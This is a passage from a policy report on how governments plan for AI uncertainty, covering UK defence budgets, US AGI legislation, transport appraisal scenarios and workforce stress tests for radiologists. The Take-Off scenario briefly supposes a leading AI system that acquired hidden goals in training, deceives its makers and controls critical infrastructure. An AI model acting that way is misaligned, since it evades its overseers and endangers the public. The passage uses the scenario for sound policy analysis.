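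The ministry expects surprisingly small savings from AI in its own offices. It wants to automate at least 20 per cent of its personnel, finance and commercial work by July 2028, yet it attributes only £0.2 billion of the £10.7 billion it hopes to save by 2030 to digital technology. Some of the £3.3 billion it expects to save on staffing may also come from digital technology. Even so, its expectations are far more cautious than those in the NHS plan, and if it has underestimated the savings from office automation, it will have money to spare.

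### Leaving room for inventions after 2030

In earlier plans the ministry assigned its equipment money ten years ahead. This time it has left some of the money for 2030 to 2035 unallocated, because it expects to buy "technology that has not yet been developed or invented". It will also raise its central reserve from 1.2 per cent of the budget this year to at least 5 per cent by 2035. None of the health, transport or education plans in the earlier sections has a reserve for unknown technology.

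The National Audit Office's *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan* (2026) found that the ministry had gained more of the flexibility it says it needs, but had not decided how to deal with growing cost pressures. Aviation Week's *UK Defense Plans Lack Detail After 2030, Auditors Warn* (2026) reports the auditors' warning of a "bow wave" of spending, meaning bills that pile up just beyond the years a plan covers in detail.

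Judging by the ministry's own figures, some of its uncommitted money already seems intended for aircraft. It plans to spend at least £70 billion on them between 2030 and 2035, or £14 billion a year, twice the present rate of about £7 billion. Britain and its partners should be starting to build the new crewed fighter in those years. By 2031 the ministry may have little left for inventions.

The ministry may also run short of money before then. Of the £10.7 billion in planned savings, £8.4 billion depends on schemes that it classes as less mature. If half of those savings don't materialise, the £4.2 billion loss would use up most of its £5 billion reserve for the four years. It would then have to make cuts, and new projects are usually easier to cut than submarines and frigates already under contract.

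An unallocated budget is useful, but an adaptive plan would also state what evidence will decide how to spend it. The ministry wants a prototype of its autonomous jet flying by 2030, when the detailed part of the plan ends. It could announce now what the jet must do, and at what price, before money moves from crewed to autonomous fighters. Without such a trigger point, those with the most to lose will heavily influence the choice in 2030.

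### Who keeps old equipment in service

The A-10, an American attack aircraft from the 1970s that supports troops on the ground, shows how hard it can be to retire military aircraft. In early 2014 the US Air Force asked to retire all of its nearly 300 A-10s, expecting to save about $4 billion over five years. Congress refused and limited retirements in successive defence laws. In 2025 the Air Force asked to retire the last 162, and Congress ordered it to keep at least 103 until the end of September 2026.

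Some of the aircraft's leading defenders represented Arizona, which has a large A-10 base near Tucson. One of them, Martha McSally, had also flown the A-10 in combat, so her vote could have reflected her district's interests, her own experience or both. The Air Force had not made its case well either. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Air Force did not have good enough information about what it would lose by retiring the aircraft.

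Contractors' influence is easier to see with the Abrams tank. In 2012 the US Army wanted to pause upgrades to its tanks for about three years because most of them were nearly new. General Dynamics, which runs the tank plant in Lima, Ohio, lobbied against the pause, and Congress voted money that the Army had not requested. Supporters of the funding argued that skilled workers would leave during a pause and that reopening the plant would use up much of the savings. Their argument had some merit, since the plant later received large orders for newer versions of the tank.

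British ministers are more open about such interests. The Ministry of Defence judged each investment partly by its effect on skills and regional economies, under criteria it agreed with the Treasury. It advertises a new military helicopter as supporting 3,300 jobs in Yeovil. Considering jobs does not always favour old technology, as the helicopter's maker also built the Navy's first full-size autonomous helicopter in Yeovil. But a project that already employs thousands of people starts with an advantage over one that has not yet hired anyone.

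Defenders of older equipment reply that it keeps proving useful. The A-10 was attacking Islamic State in Iraq within a year of the first attempt to retire it. In this year's war with Iran, the RAF quickly fitted its Typhoons with guided rockets that could shoot down drones for a fraction of the cost of its usual missiles. An old aircraft with a new weapon can sometimes do the job of a new one, and it is available immediately.

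This is a good argument against scrapping equipment before its replacement works, which is the risk the Marines took, but a less convincing one for keeping equipment indefinitely. Almost any aircraft is useful to somebody, so planners have to ask what else the money would buy. The A-10 has done best against enemies with weak air defences, and its upkeep takes money and mechanics from aircraft that could survive stronger defences.

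### A committee on artificial general intelligence

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the law that protected the last A-10s, also requires the Pentagon to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that could do most of the mental work people now do. It became law on 18 December 2025. The annual act sets defence policy, and members of Congress attach many other proposals to it because it is one of the few bills that always pass. The fiscal 2026 act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*), many of them meant to speed up its adoption.

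AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) summarises the provision on AGI, which required the secretary of defense to set up a steering committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. According to Lawfare, its members are senior defence officials who must forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing, and write policies to reduce the risks. Few legislatures have given a civilian ministry such a direct order.

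Congress did not define AGI in the final text. An earlier version, quoted by Lawfare, defined it as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Leaving out the definition avoids a dispute over wording, and the committee can write its own. Until it does, nobody can say what observation would show that AGI had arrived or was close, so the Pentagon cannot set a trigger point for it.

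There is little public evidence that the committee has begun work. In July 2026, three months after the deadline for setting it up, Basumallik and colleagues still wrote that officials "will formulate" the policy through it. This is only weak evidence that work had not begun, because they were summarising what the law requires. The report due in January should show more clearly whether it has.

Quarterly meetings may be too slow. METR tracks the best AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. That length doubled about every three months in the two years to February 2026, so at that rate it would double between meetings. Senior officials can't meet every week about a single technology, but their staff could track a few such measures and call a meeting when one passes a preset level.

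The plans and decisions in this section compare as follows on the scale of inclusion:

| Plan or decision | What it did about new technology | Degree of inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Force Design 2030, US Marines, 2020 | Gave up tanks and most cannon to pay for missiles and drones | Changing a decision |
| Strategic Defence Review, Britain, 2025 | Made AI and autonomy a priority and proposed a target mix for the Army | Put into numbers, without a detailed budget |
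| Defence Investment Plan, Britain, 2026 | Replaced planned warships with a partly uncrewed fleet and kept most other large programmes | Changing a decision at sea and in part of the Army, put into numbers elsewhere |
| AI Futures Steering Committee, United States, 2025 | Ordered officials to study AGI and report | Mentioned |

The committee's work could still affect the budget, though probably not soon. The Pentagon normally sends Congress its request for the next fiscal year in February, and it will have largely settled its fiscal 2028 request by the time the committee's report is due. Unless Congress amends that request to reflect the findings, they could first shape the budget for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. By then, if the AI Futures Project is right, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will have existed for most of a year or longer.

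## Standard scenarios in British transport appraisal

American regions can decide whether their traffic forecasts account for self-driving cars. In England, a council that wants money from the Department for Transport for a road or a tram has to consider how the scheme would perform in several possible futures. This is part of appraisal, the process of working out whether a scheme is worth its cost.

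The scheme's promoters, as officials call the people who propose it, start by modelling journeys with and without it. They put a money value on the difference, usually over 60 years. For a road, most of that value is time saved. Then they calculate

benefit–cost ratio = value of the benefits / cost to the public budget

The Department for Transport classes a benefit-cost ratio between 1 and 1.5 as low value for money, 1.5 to 2 as medium, and 2 to 4 as high. A bypass that saves each driver five minutes is worth more if more people drive on it, so the ratio depends heavily on the traffic forecast.

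Promoters of transport schemes take their main benefit-cost ratio from the core scenario. In August 2022 the Department for Transport also published seven alternatives, the common analytical scenarios. Promoters can copy the inputs for their models from the department's *Common analytical scenarios data book* (2022).

### The seven scenarios

| Scenario | What the department assumes | Road traffic compared with the core |
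|---|---|---|
| High economy | GDP is 28% above the core in 2050, and the population reaches 85.4 million | Higher |
| Low economy | GDP is 21% below the core in 2050, and the population reaches only 67.9 million | Lower |
| Regional | People and jobs shift away from London and its neighbouring regions | Lower around London, higher in some other regions |
| Behavioural change | People work and shop from home more, and fewer young people learn to drive | Lower |
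| Technology | Self-driving and electric cars spread quickly | Much higher |
| Vehicle-led decarbonisation | Drivers switch quickly to electric cars, which stay cheap to run | Higher |
| Mode-balanced decarbonisation | Drivers switch just as quickly, but electric cars cost as much to run as petrol ones | Lower |

The department attaches no probabilities to these futures and tells analysts to present them with equal prominence. In *The Use of Scenarios in Transport Modelling and Appraisal*, a review that the department commissioned, Rohr and Batley found no other country with a comparable set. Two Norwegian studies they read concluded that a standard set would save local authorities time and money. Rohr and Batley also point out that some of the seven scenarios change only one factor, which makes them closer to a simple sensitivity test than to a full picture of a different future.

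### The technology scenario

In the technology scenario, self-driving vehicles make up this share of all vehicles on the road:

| Year | 2025 | 2036 | 2041 | 2047 | 2052 | 2058 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |

The Department for Transport describes this as a particularly stretching "what-if", not a prediction. Britain has about 34 million cars, so 10 per cent would be 3.4 million self-driving cars within ten years. Waymo's American fleet this autumn was a little over a thousandth of that. But Britons buy roughly two million new cars a year, so about one in six sold over the next decade would have to be self-driving, which is a lot but not absurd.

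Modellers then change four assumptions about how people travel. They raise the share of people with driving licences to more than 92 per cent by 2061, to represent people who can't drive now but could use a car that drives itself. They assume that people over 75 make more trips, closer to the number that younger people without jobs make. They lower the value of travel time, because someone who can work or rest in the car will put up with a longer journey. Finally, they lower the average number of people per car to allow for cars that travel empty.

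The cars also become almost entirely electric by 2050, faster than current law requires. GDP and population are the same as in the core scenario. By 2060, traffic has grown about two and a half times as much as in the core scenario. If traffic grew by 20 per cent in the core scenario, it would grow by about 50 per cent in the technology scenario.

More traffic usually strengthens the case for a road, but the lower value of time weakens it. Suppose 25 per cent more people use a new bypass, and each values a saved minute 20 per cent less. The total value of the time saved is then unchanged, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. In practice, delays on a busy road grow faster than traffic, so the benefits would probably still rise. But promoters who leave out the change in the value of time will overstate the benefits.

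This step is easy to leave out. The department's appraisal software can't handle the scenario in a single run, so analysts have to run it twice with different inputs and combine the results. The department itself had to correct the scenario's values of time after publishing them.

Modellers also assume that people own their self-driving cars, whereas the driverless cars now carrying passengers in American cities are taxis. A larger gap is that AI in this scenario changes how people travel but not how they work. The department lists automation as an economic uncertainty, yet none of the seven scenarios combines higher incomes with fewer jobs. In its high economy scenario, employment in 2050 is 12 per cent above the core scenario, but in the extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists modelled for the United States, the economy grows much faster while unemployment rises sharply. A road to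 a business park might then be half empty while a road to the coast was jammed, and a promoter who ran all seven scenarios would not discover this.

### How much testing a scheme needs

Scenario tests take a lot of work. A promoter with three possible designs has to model each of them, and the situation without any of them, in at least two future years. This requires at least eight model runs for the core scenario, and at least 64 if the promoter adds all seven alternative scenarios.

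The department therefore applies a rule of proportionality, under which the expected gain from a better decision should exceed the cost of the analysis. It sorts schemes by their likely impact:

| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cost | Under £50m | £50m–£500m | Over £500m |
| First business case | A discussion in words | Calculations for the most important scenarios, on shortlisted designs | The same, on some of the longer list of designs |
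| Later business cases | Calculations for one high and one low case | Calculations for the most important scenarios, on the best designs | The same, on every shortlisted design |

Besides cost, promoters should consider how long the asset will last, how controversial the scheme is, and whether its benefit-cost ratio is close to the boundary between two value-for-money categories. Even for the smallest scheme, they must explain in words whether each scenario they use would make it better or worse value. Promoters of a high-impact scheme who use the standard set must justify leaving out any of its seven scenarios.

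The rule is sensible for any single scheme, because a project such as a roundabout improvement does not justify 64 model runs. But councils build many small schemes, and if promoters test each one only against high and low growth, the country could spend billions of pounds on roads without anyone calculating how self-driving cars would affect their value.

Promoters can also avoid the technology scenario by writing their own set. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (October 2025) announced that scenario analysis would be compulsory, but that promoters would have to use the seven standard scenarios only if they had none of their own. Those who write their own start with five to eight short stories about the future. For each, they ask what would have to be true for the scheme to fall into the highest or lowest category of value for money. They then take the most extreme of these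 as their upper and lower cases. Travel must grow at least 50 per cent more than in the core scenario in the upper case, and at least 50 per cent less in the lower.

Asking what would make a scheme fail is a good way to find its weak points. Anyone who asked this about a suburban tram would soon think of cheap driverless vans. But a promoter who wanted to avoid the subject could meet the 50 per cent rule by varying only population and income.

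### An invented bypass and an invented tram

The Department for Transport illustrates the method with an invented scheme. The scheme's benefit-cost ratio is 1.5 in the core scenario, 2.0 in the technology scenario and 1.1 in the low economy scenario, the lowest of the seven. Suppose this scheme is a bypass costing £200 million, and a minister could spend the same money on a tram instead. The tram's figures below are also invented, on the assumption that self-driving cars would take many of its passengers.

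| Scenario | Bypass: benefits | Bypass: ratio | Tram: benefits | Tram: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | £300m | 1.5 | £340m | 1.7 |
| Low economy | £220m | 1.1 | £260m | 1.3 |
| Technology | £400m | 2.0 | £180m | 0.9 |

A minister who saw only the core scenario would choose the tram, but one who wanted to avoid the worst outcome would choose the bypass, because it is the only scheme whose benefits exceed its cost in all three scenarios. Another rule is to minimise the largest regret, meaning how much worse a choice could turn out than the other would have. The largest regret is 0.2 points of the benefit-cost ratio for the bypass and 1.1 for the tram, so this rule also favours the bypass. Rohr and Batley list six such rules and warn that they can rank the same schemes differently. They found that many agencies want transport schemes to be robust, but none sets out how to measure robustness.

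The minister could also ask how likely the technology scenario would have to be to change the decision. If *p* is its probability and the only alternative is the core scenario, the average ratios are

bypass: 1.5 + 0.5*p*

tram: 1.7 − 0.8*p*

These are equal when *p* is about 0.15, so the minister only needs to judge whether the chance is clearly above or below 15 per cent. Since the department gives no odds, ministers will have to guess, and they may guess worse than its analysts would.

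The minister has choices besides building one scheme or the other. The city could start with buses and protect the land for a later tram, or the bypass could open with one lane in each direction and room for a second. Either would cost money now, and the minister can use the table to judge whether the flexibility is worth it.

Technology may not be the biggest uncertainty, however. In the department's example, the bypass's ratio ranges from 0.8 to 2.2 depending on the construction cost, and none of the seven scenarios changes it as much. A minister worried about wasting money on this bypass should probably ask about the builder's estimate first.

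### Do scenarios change experts' minds?

A table of ratios is useful only if it can change somebody's mind. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) tested whether scenarios change minds. They found only three earlier experiments on how scenarios affect judgement, all with students. Their own participants included heads of freight companies, transport executives and government planners, who attended workshops at a state transport department, a seaport and a federal transport agency in the United States. The agencies told participants that their answers would inform real plans.

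A few days before the workshops at the state department and the port, participants answered a survey about 15 or 16 possible investments, such as highways and rail lines. They said whether the agency should make each investment, looking 30 years ahead, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one scenario about the future of freight, keeping a similar mix of organisations in every group.

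Each group spent the morning on its own scenario. Members watched a video set in that future and discussed what the region would need. Then they used poker chips to divide 100 points each among the investments, and vetoed one to three that they thought wasteful. After lunch the groups presented their results to one another. Participants answered the survey again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

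By then, 55 per cent of the judgements at the state department and almost 70 per cent of those at the port had changed, but the experts had not become less sure of themselves. Average confidence at the port was 81 per cent both before and after.

The changes tended to follow the scenario. At the port, when experts changed their minds in the morning about an investment that suited their group's scenario, they became more favourable 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for all changed judgements. When they changed their minds about an investment their group had found wasteful, they became less favourable 69 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent overall. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed about 36 per cent of their judgements, roughly half the rate of everyone else. That may partly reflect the survey's design, because someone who is already certain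 can't become more so.

At the federal agency, the researchers tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. They asked 27 experts how the government should invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure and gave them four options, ranging from building specific projects to setting money aside. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65 per cent before the workshop to 50 per cent afterwards, while the share favouring the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

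These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The study had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have changed as many minds. The experts' own votes determined which investments suited a scenario, so their later judgements were likely to agree with those votes anyway. In the test of flexibility, the researchers treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Respondents could also see from the questionnaire which options were more flexible.

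The workshops were also far more intensive than British appraisal. Participants spent half a day imagining a single future and arguing about it with colleagues, while a British minister is more likely to see a row of eight numbers and probably remembers mainly the first.

### Has a scenario changed a scheme?

Rohr and Batley looked for evidence that scenarios affect decisions. They collected 117 papers and reports from several countries, studied the 22 most relevant, and found that none showed how scenario analysis had influenced a decision. They recommend a formal evaluation of the seven British scenarios.

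Their search covered research and official guidance, not the business cases of individual schemes. Promoters may well have redesigned a junction or dropped a weak option after running the scenarios, without anyone writing a paper about it. But promoters have had the scenarios since 2022, and a clear example would have been useful to a department deciding what to do with them. On the scale of inclusion, the department has put self-driving cars into numbers, but nobody has yet shown that those numbers changed a decision.

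The special status of the core scenario may be one reason. The Department for Transport calls it the best basis for decisions and keeps it partly to stop promoters from picking whichever future makes their scheme look best. Rohr and Batley cite critics who object that a central forecast looks far more likely than it is. Both arguments have merit. In his 2024 review of forecasting at the Bank of England, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, suggested keeping the central forecast but giving it less emphasis and publishing alternatives beside it.

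Slow, expensive models are another obstacle. Norwegian transport agencies wanted to test their plans for cutting emissions against numerical scenarios, but ran short of time and money and used qualitative ones instead. Simpler models might help. Rohr and Batley describe a study for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission that compared a simple model with the department's detailed ones. The simple model gave traffic growth of 30 to 45 per cent over 25 years, compared with 21 to 34 per cent from the detailed ones, possibly because only the simple model included self-driving vehicles. After allowing for differences in inputs, the researchers judged the results broadly comparable. A council could use a model like that to test a small scheme against the technology scenario at little cost.

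### A replacement that will take years

An earlier edition of the toolkit called the seven scenarios "central" to how the Department for Transport intended to deal with uncertainty. In its *Summary of upcoming changes to uncertainty scenario guidance* (December 2025), the department said that the scenarios did not work for all users and that it would not publish another set in this format. It wants promoters to use scenarios that better fit their own schemes, and plans to cover freight, walking, cycling and new kinds of transport more fully. It expects to develop the new guidance "over the next few years".

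The department designed one of the seven scenarios, called behavioural change, partly around the pandemic. In it, people make 39 per cent fewer commuting trips in 2041 than in the core scenario. Travel has since recovered more than the behavioural change scenario implied, and the department now advises promoters not to rely on it as their low case.

Promoters can still use the old set in the meantime. In December 2025 the department updated the data for five of the seven scenarios, including the technology scenario, but did not rerun its national traffic model. Promoters therefore have to combine new assumptions about electric cars with traffic projections from 2022.

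The department intends to keep a core scenario and some form of high-growth and low-growth scenarios. If those became the only standard tests, public transport schemes would be tested too leniently. In a high-growth future, people travel more by every means, so a tram gains passengers. Self-driving cars could increase travel just as much but leave the tram half empty.

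## The British government's AI scenarios for 2030

The transport department wrote its seven scenarios for its own field. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, has written broader AI scenarios for every ministry to use. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wants them to become "a shared baseline". Without one, an education ministry might retrain redundant clerks as care workers while the health ministry assumes that machines will do much of that work.

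The office developed the first set of scenarios in a hurry in 2023, for the international summit on AI safety that November. The full report is dated January 2024, but the office published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

The first edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), explains the method. With help from more than 70 experts, officials listed 27 things that could shape AI by 2030 and that nobody could predict well, such as the supply of computing power and people's ability to control AI systems. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties, factors that are both important and highly uncertain, and wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for each:

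| Critical uncertainty | One extreme in 2030 | The other extreme in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and people supervise it | An early form of AGI sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership and access | A few large companies control AI | Many start-ups and open-source developers offer it |
| Safety | Safety methods keep pace with AI | Critical systems rely on AI that nobody has fully tested |
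| Use | Businesses develop few attractive AI products | AI is part of daily life and work |
| International relations | Countries align their rules and share resources | Rules diverge and conflict disrupts supplies |

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2^5 = 32 combinations. The office used a method called morphological analysis, which checks every outcome against every outcome of the other four uncertainties. That makes 40 pairs, and each incoherent pair rules out eight combinations. For example, if experts decide that AI cannot stay weak and still become part of everyone's daily life, they can strike out all eight combinations of low capability and high use.

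Thirteen combinations remained. The experts voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting. The office then scored each one from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty and wrote a story about it. This procedure is a good way to avoid futures that contradict themselves. But because the experts chose for variety, they may have dropped the most likely combination as uninteresting.

### What the 2026 edition changed

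The new edition adds a sixth critical uncertainty, labour displacement, meaning how far AI replaces workers instead of helping them. The first edition treated this as part of how much people use AI. The distinction matters for workforce plans because a hospital where every doctor uses AI might employ as many doctors as before or half as many.

Six uncertainties would give 64 combinations, but the office mostly revised its five existing scenarios. It rewrote all the evidence and merged two scenarios about very advanced AI into one, Take-Off. It also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth. The first edition had deliberately left out any largely favourable future because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action.

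The five scenarios now score as follows:

| Scenario | Capability | Open access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A capability score of 1 still means AI that is substantially better than the systems of mid-2026.

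### Five futures for the Department for Education

The office leaves each ministry to work out what the scenarios mean for its own field. The Department for Education might reason as follows.

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power and good data, and AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early twentieth century. AI writes nearly all software, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff in fields such as accountancy and customer service. The department could keep most of its courses, but it would need a new way for school leavers to enter accountancy if firms stopped hiring beginners.

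In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but anyone can download models nearly as good as the best, and AI spreads at the speed of the internet. Schools could run their own tutoring software cheaply. But criminals would have the same models, so the department might spend much of the saving protecting pupils' records.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, by 2030 AI can do most of what a remote worker can. Laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. About half of businesses adopt AI, wages rise and unemployment stays stable. Adults would need courses in directing and checking AI. Many workers in this scenario can't cope when the software fails, which supports the curriculum panel's case for teaching knowledge that pupils can use without it.

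In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but most firms use it to replace staff. From 2029 large numbers of office workers lose their jobs, and only half find new ones. Entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors. Much of the profit goes to two American companies, and Britain's tax revenue falls. The department would face heavy demand for retraining in care work and manual trades as its budget shrank.

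In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading AI system acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical infrastructure. The office expects AI this capable to raise fundamental questions about the purpose of education. A more practical job for the department would be to make sure schools could stay open if the government had to switch the AI systems off.

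### A stress test of radiology training

In its guidance on stress tests, the office tells officials to ask what would help or hinder a policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or adapt today. The invented health ministry from the first section, for example, has 1,000 radiologists. Forty leave each year, and it trains 40 to replace them. In its core scenario, it will need about 1,340 by 2041, so it plans to double its training places to 80 a year from autumn 2027.

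Specialist training takes five years, so ten larger groups would qualify between 2032 and 2041. If 4 per cent of the extra radiologists leave each year, the number still working in 2041 is

40 × (1 + 0.96 + 0.96^2 + … + 0.96^9) ≈ 335

This is almost exactly what the core scenario requires. For the five AI scenarios, planners must choose their own yearly growth rates for demand (*g*) and productivity (*p*), because the office gives none for medical scans. The rates below are illustrative, and the formula is unchanged.

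| Scenario | *g* | *p* | Radiologists needed in 2041 | Result with 80 places | Result with 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 2.5% | 1% | 1,250 | 90 too many | 250 too few |
| Open Frontier | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1,160 | 180 too many | 160 too few |
| Augmented Growth | 5% | 3% | 1,330 | About right | 330 too few |
| Transformation Economy | 4% | 8% | 570 | 770 too many | 430 too many |
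| Take-Off | 5% | 15% | 260 | 1,080 too many | 740 too many |

In Augmented Growth, productivity grows six times as fast as in the core scenario, yet the ministry needs just as many radiologists. Doctors order more scans because they are cheaper, and a person still has to check each one. In the last two scenarios even the current intake is too large, so no single number of training places is right in all five scenarios.

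Some of the ministry's other choices do hold up everywhere:

| Choice | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to 80 places a year for ten years | Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and, less well, Open Frontier | Transformation Economy, Take-Off |
| Sign a ten-year contract with one software supplier | Possibly Augmented Growth | Slow Burn (saves little), Open Frontier (cheaper rivals appear), the other two (too much dependence on foreign firms) |
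| Set the number of places one year at a time | All five | None |
| Record how many scans each radiologist handles, and the errors | All five | None |
| Train radiologists to catch the software's mistakes and to work without it | All five | None |
| Share the first years of training with specialties that need more physical work | All five | None |

Setting the number of training places each year makes the largest difference. If the ministry doubles its intake in 2027, 2028 and 2029, then recognises the Transformation Economy scenario in 2030 and stops, it will have trained 120 extra people instead of 400. Some of those 120 could move to another specialty if their early training was broad enough. The ministry would pay for the flexibility of annual decisions, because hospitals are reluctant to hire teaching staff for an expansion that may last only three years.

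### What the scenarios leave out

The office gives no probabilities, and the ministry can't get them by counting scenarios. Doubling the places isn't 60 per cent likely to succeed just because it works tolerably in three of the five. Suppose the ministry has to fix the intake now for the whole period and considers the first three scenarios equally likely. If each missing radiologist does as much harm as each surplus one, doubling is better than leaving the intake unchanged only if the last two scenarios have a combined probability below about 32 per cent. If a missing radiologist does twice as much harm, the threshold rises to about 55 per cent. Officials can therefore agree to double the places if their estimates range from 5 to 20 per cent, but not if they range from 20 to 60 per cent.

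The scenarios also deliberately leave out anything the British government might do, so that ministries can test their own policies against them. The Government Office for Science concedes that it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The omission matters a great deal for radiology, because the government decides whether software may report on a scan without a doctor. By requiring a doctor's signature, ministers could keep radiology in something like Augmented Growth even while banks and law firms went through Transformation Economy. A ministry therefore has to run its stress test a second time with its own likely response included. If every ministry guesses separately how the others will respond, they will soon be planning from different baselines.

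The scenarios also stop too early, in 2030. The first extra radiologist would not qualify until two years later, and the defence plan runs to 2035 and the 2023 NHS workforce plan to 2036/37. Each scenario ends with a short outlook to 2040, which may be the most useful part for long-term planners, although the office describes it as much more uncertain. In Augmented Growth, the economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 per cent a year, but the laws and customs that kept people involved may weaken. The ministry's need for radiologists could then start to fall just as the larger groups of trainees qualified. In Transformation Economy, large-scale automation of physical work looks increasingly likely by 2040, which would threaten the new job of a clerk who had retrained as a warehouse worker.

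### How the scenarios compare with AI in late 2026

The Government Office for Science did its original research between April and September 2023. Its paper from that October, *Future risks of frontier AI*, already outlined five scenarios and described AI agents that frequently got stuck in a loop. The full report came out a year and a half later, when its evidence was badly out of date, as the office had warned parts of it might soon be. The office was much quicker with the second edition, which came out in June 2026 and included evidence from as late as that spring.

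The new edition groups the five scenarios into three capability trajectories. In the first, which covers Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, and AI in 2030 is still poor at producing new insights. Robots in this trajectory do repetitive jobs in controlled places such as factories, but Waymo's taxis already drive themselves through San Francisco. A transport ministry should therefore not take this trajectory as its cautious case, even though the taxis are specialised machines and provide little evidence of what general-purpose AI can do.

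The office describes the second trajectory as a continuation of current trends. In it, AI can complete tasks by 2030 that would take an experienced person a month or longer. The length of software tasks AI could complete was 12 hours by METR's measure in February 2026, and a working month of about 160 hours is less than four doublings away. The office's evidence annex cites an older estimate that the length doubles every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach month-long software tasks by about April 2028. At the pace of the two years to February 2026, it would reach them in January 2027. AI may progress more slowly on messier work, but for software the trajectory looks more like a slowdown.

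In the third trajectory, Take-Off, AI surpasses experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The most extreme official scenario is therefore at least a year slower than a future the group considers about as likely as not.

The office reports that only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and that less than a third of employees in those firms did. That level of use is closest to the Slow Burn scenario. In late 2026, AI was improving rapidly but was lightly used, and none of the five scenarios has that combination in 2030. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The first edition included such a scenario, with a capability score of 5 and a use score of 2, but the office merged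 it into Take-Off.

The office accepts that adoption of capable AI could stay low if laws, old habits or high costs limit its use. This may be the most important case for the invented health ministry to add. The software would read scans very well, but most hospitals could not connect it to their records, so the ministry would still need nearly all of its 1,340 radiologists.

### Can scenarios distort judgement?

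The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail several ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158 per cent. The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they assigned higher probabilities to events that did not happen. Open-minded people who specialised in the subject were affected most, although open-minded experts usually forecast better than those who rely on one big theory.

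This is probably because detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to happen. If a story has five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 17 per cent chance of coming true. Take-Off has at least five steps, including an arms race, a merger of American AI companies with the state, and an AI system that deceives its makers. Officials who spend a morning working through it could easily come to believe it more than they should.

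As a precaution, officials could write down probabilities for the three capability trajectories before and after the exercise and check that each set adds up to 100 per cent. This check works only for outcomes that exclude one another, so it would not suit the five scenarios, which the office expects the real future to mix.

*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) reports that scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge by anything except plausibility. On this view, scenarios are for finding a plan's weak points, just as an engineer can test a bridge against a great flood without predicting one. This argument works for choices that make sense in every scenario. The invented ministry can start recording errors without knowing how likely each scenario is. But it needs those odds to choose between 40 and 80 places,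 just as the engineer needs to know whether the flood comes every ten years or every ten thousand before asking for a taller bridge. Officials will weigh the scenarios somehow, and if they don't write down the odds they are using, they may give too much weight to the most vivid story.

Tetlock and his co-author Peter Scoblic want planners to combine scenarios with forecasts, as Scoblic argues in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). They think scenarios are often "too panoramic" to be useful and forecasts too narrow (Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020). *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a five-step version of this approach from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, partly adapted from the British office's own toolkit. Planners identify the factors that are most important and most uncertain, since forecasts about those are the most useful. The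 health ministry might ask forecasters how likely it is that a fifth of its hospitals will let software clear normal chest X-rays without a doctor by the end of 2029. An answer of 5 per cent would make Transformation Economy seem unlikely for radiology, while 60 per cent would be a reason to stop the expansion early.

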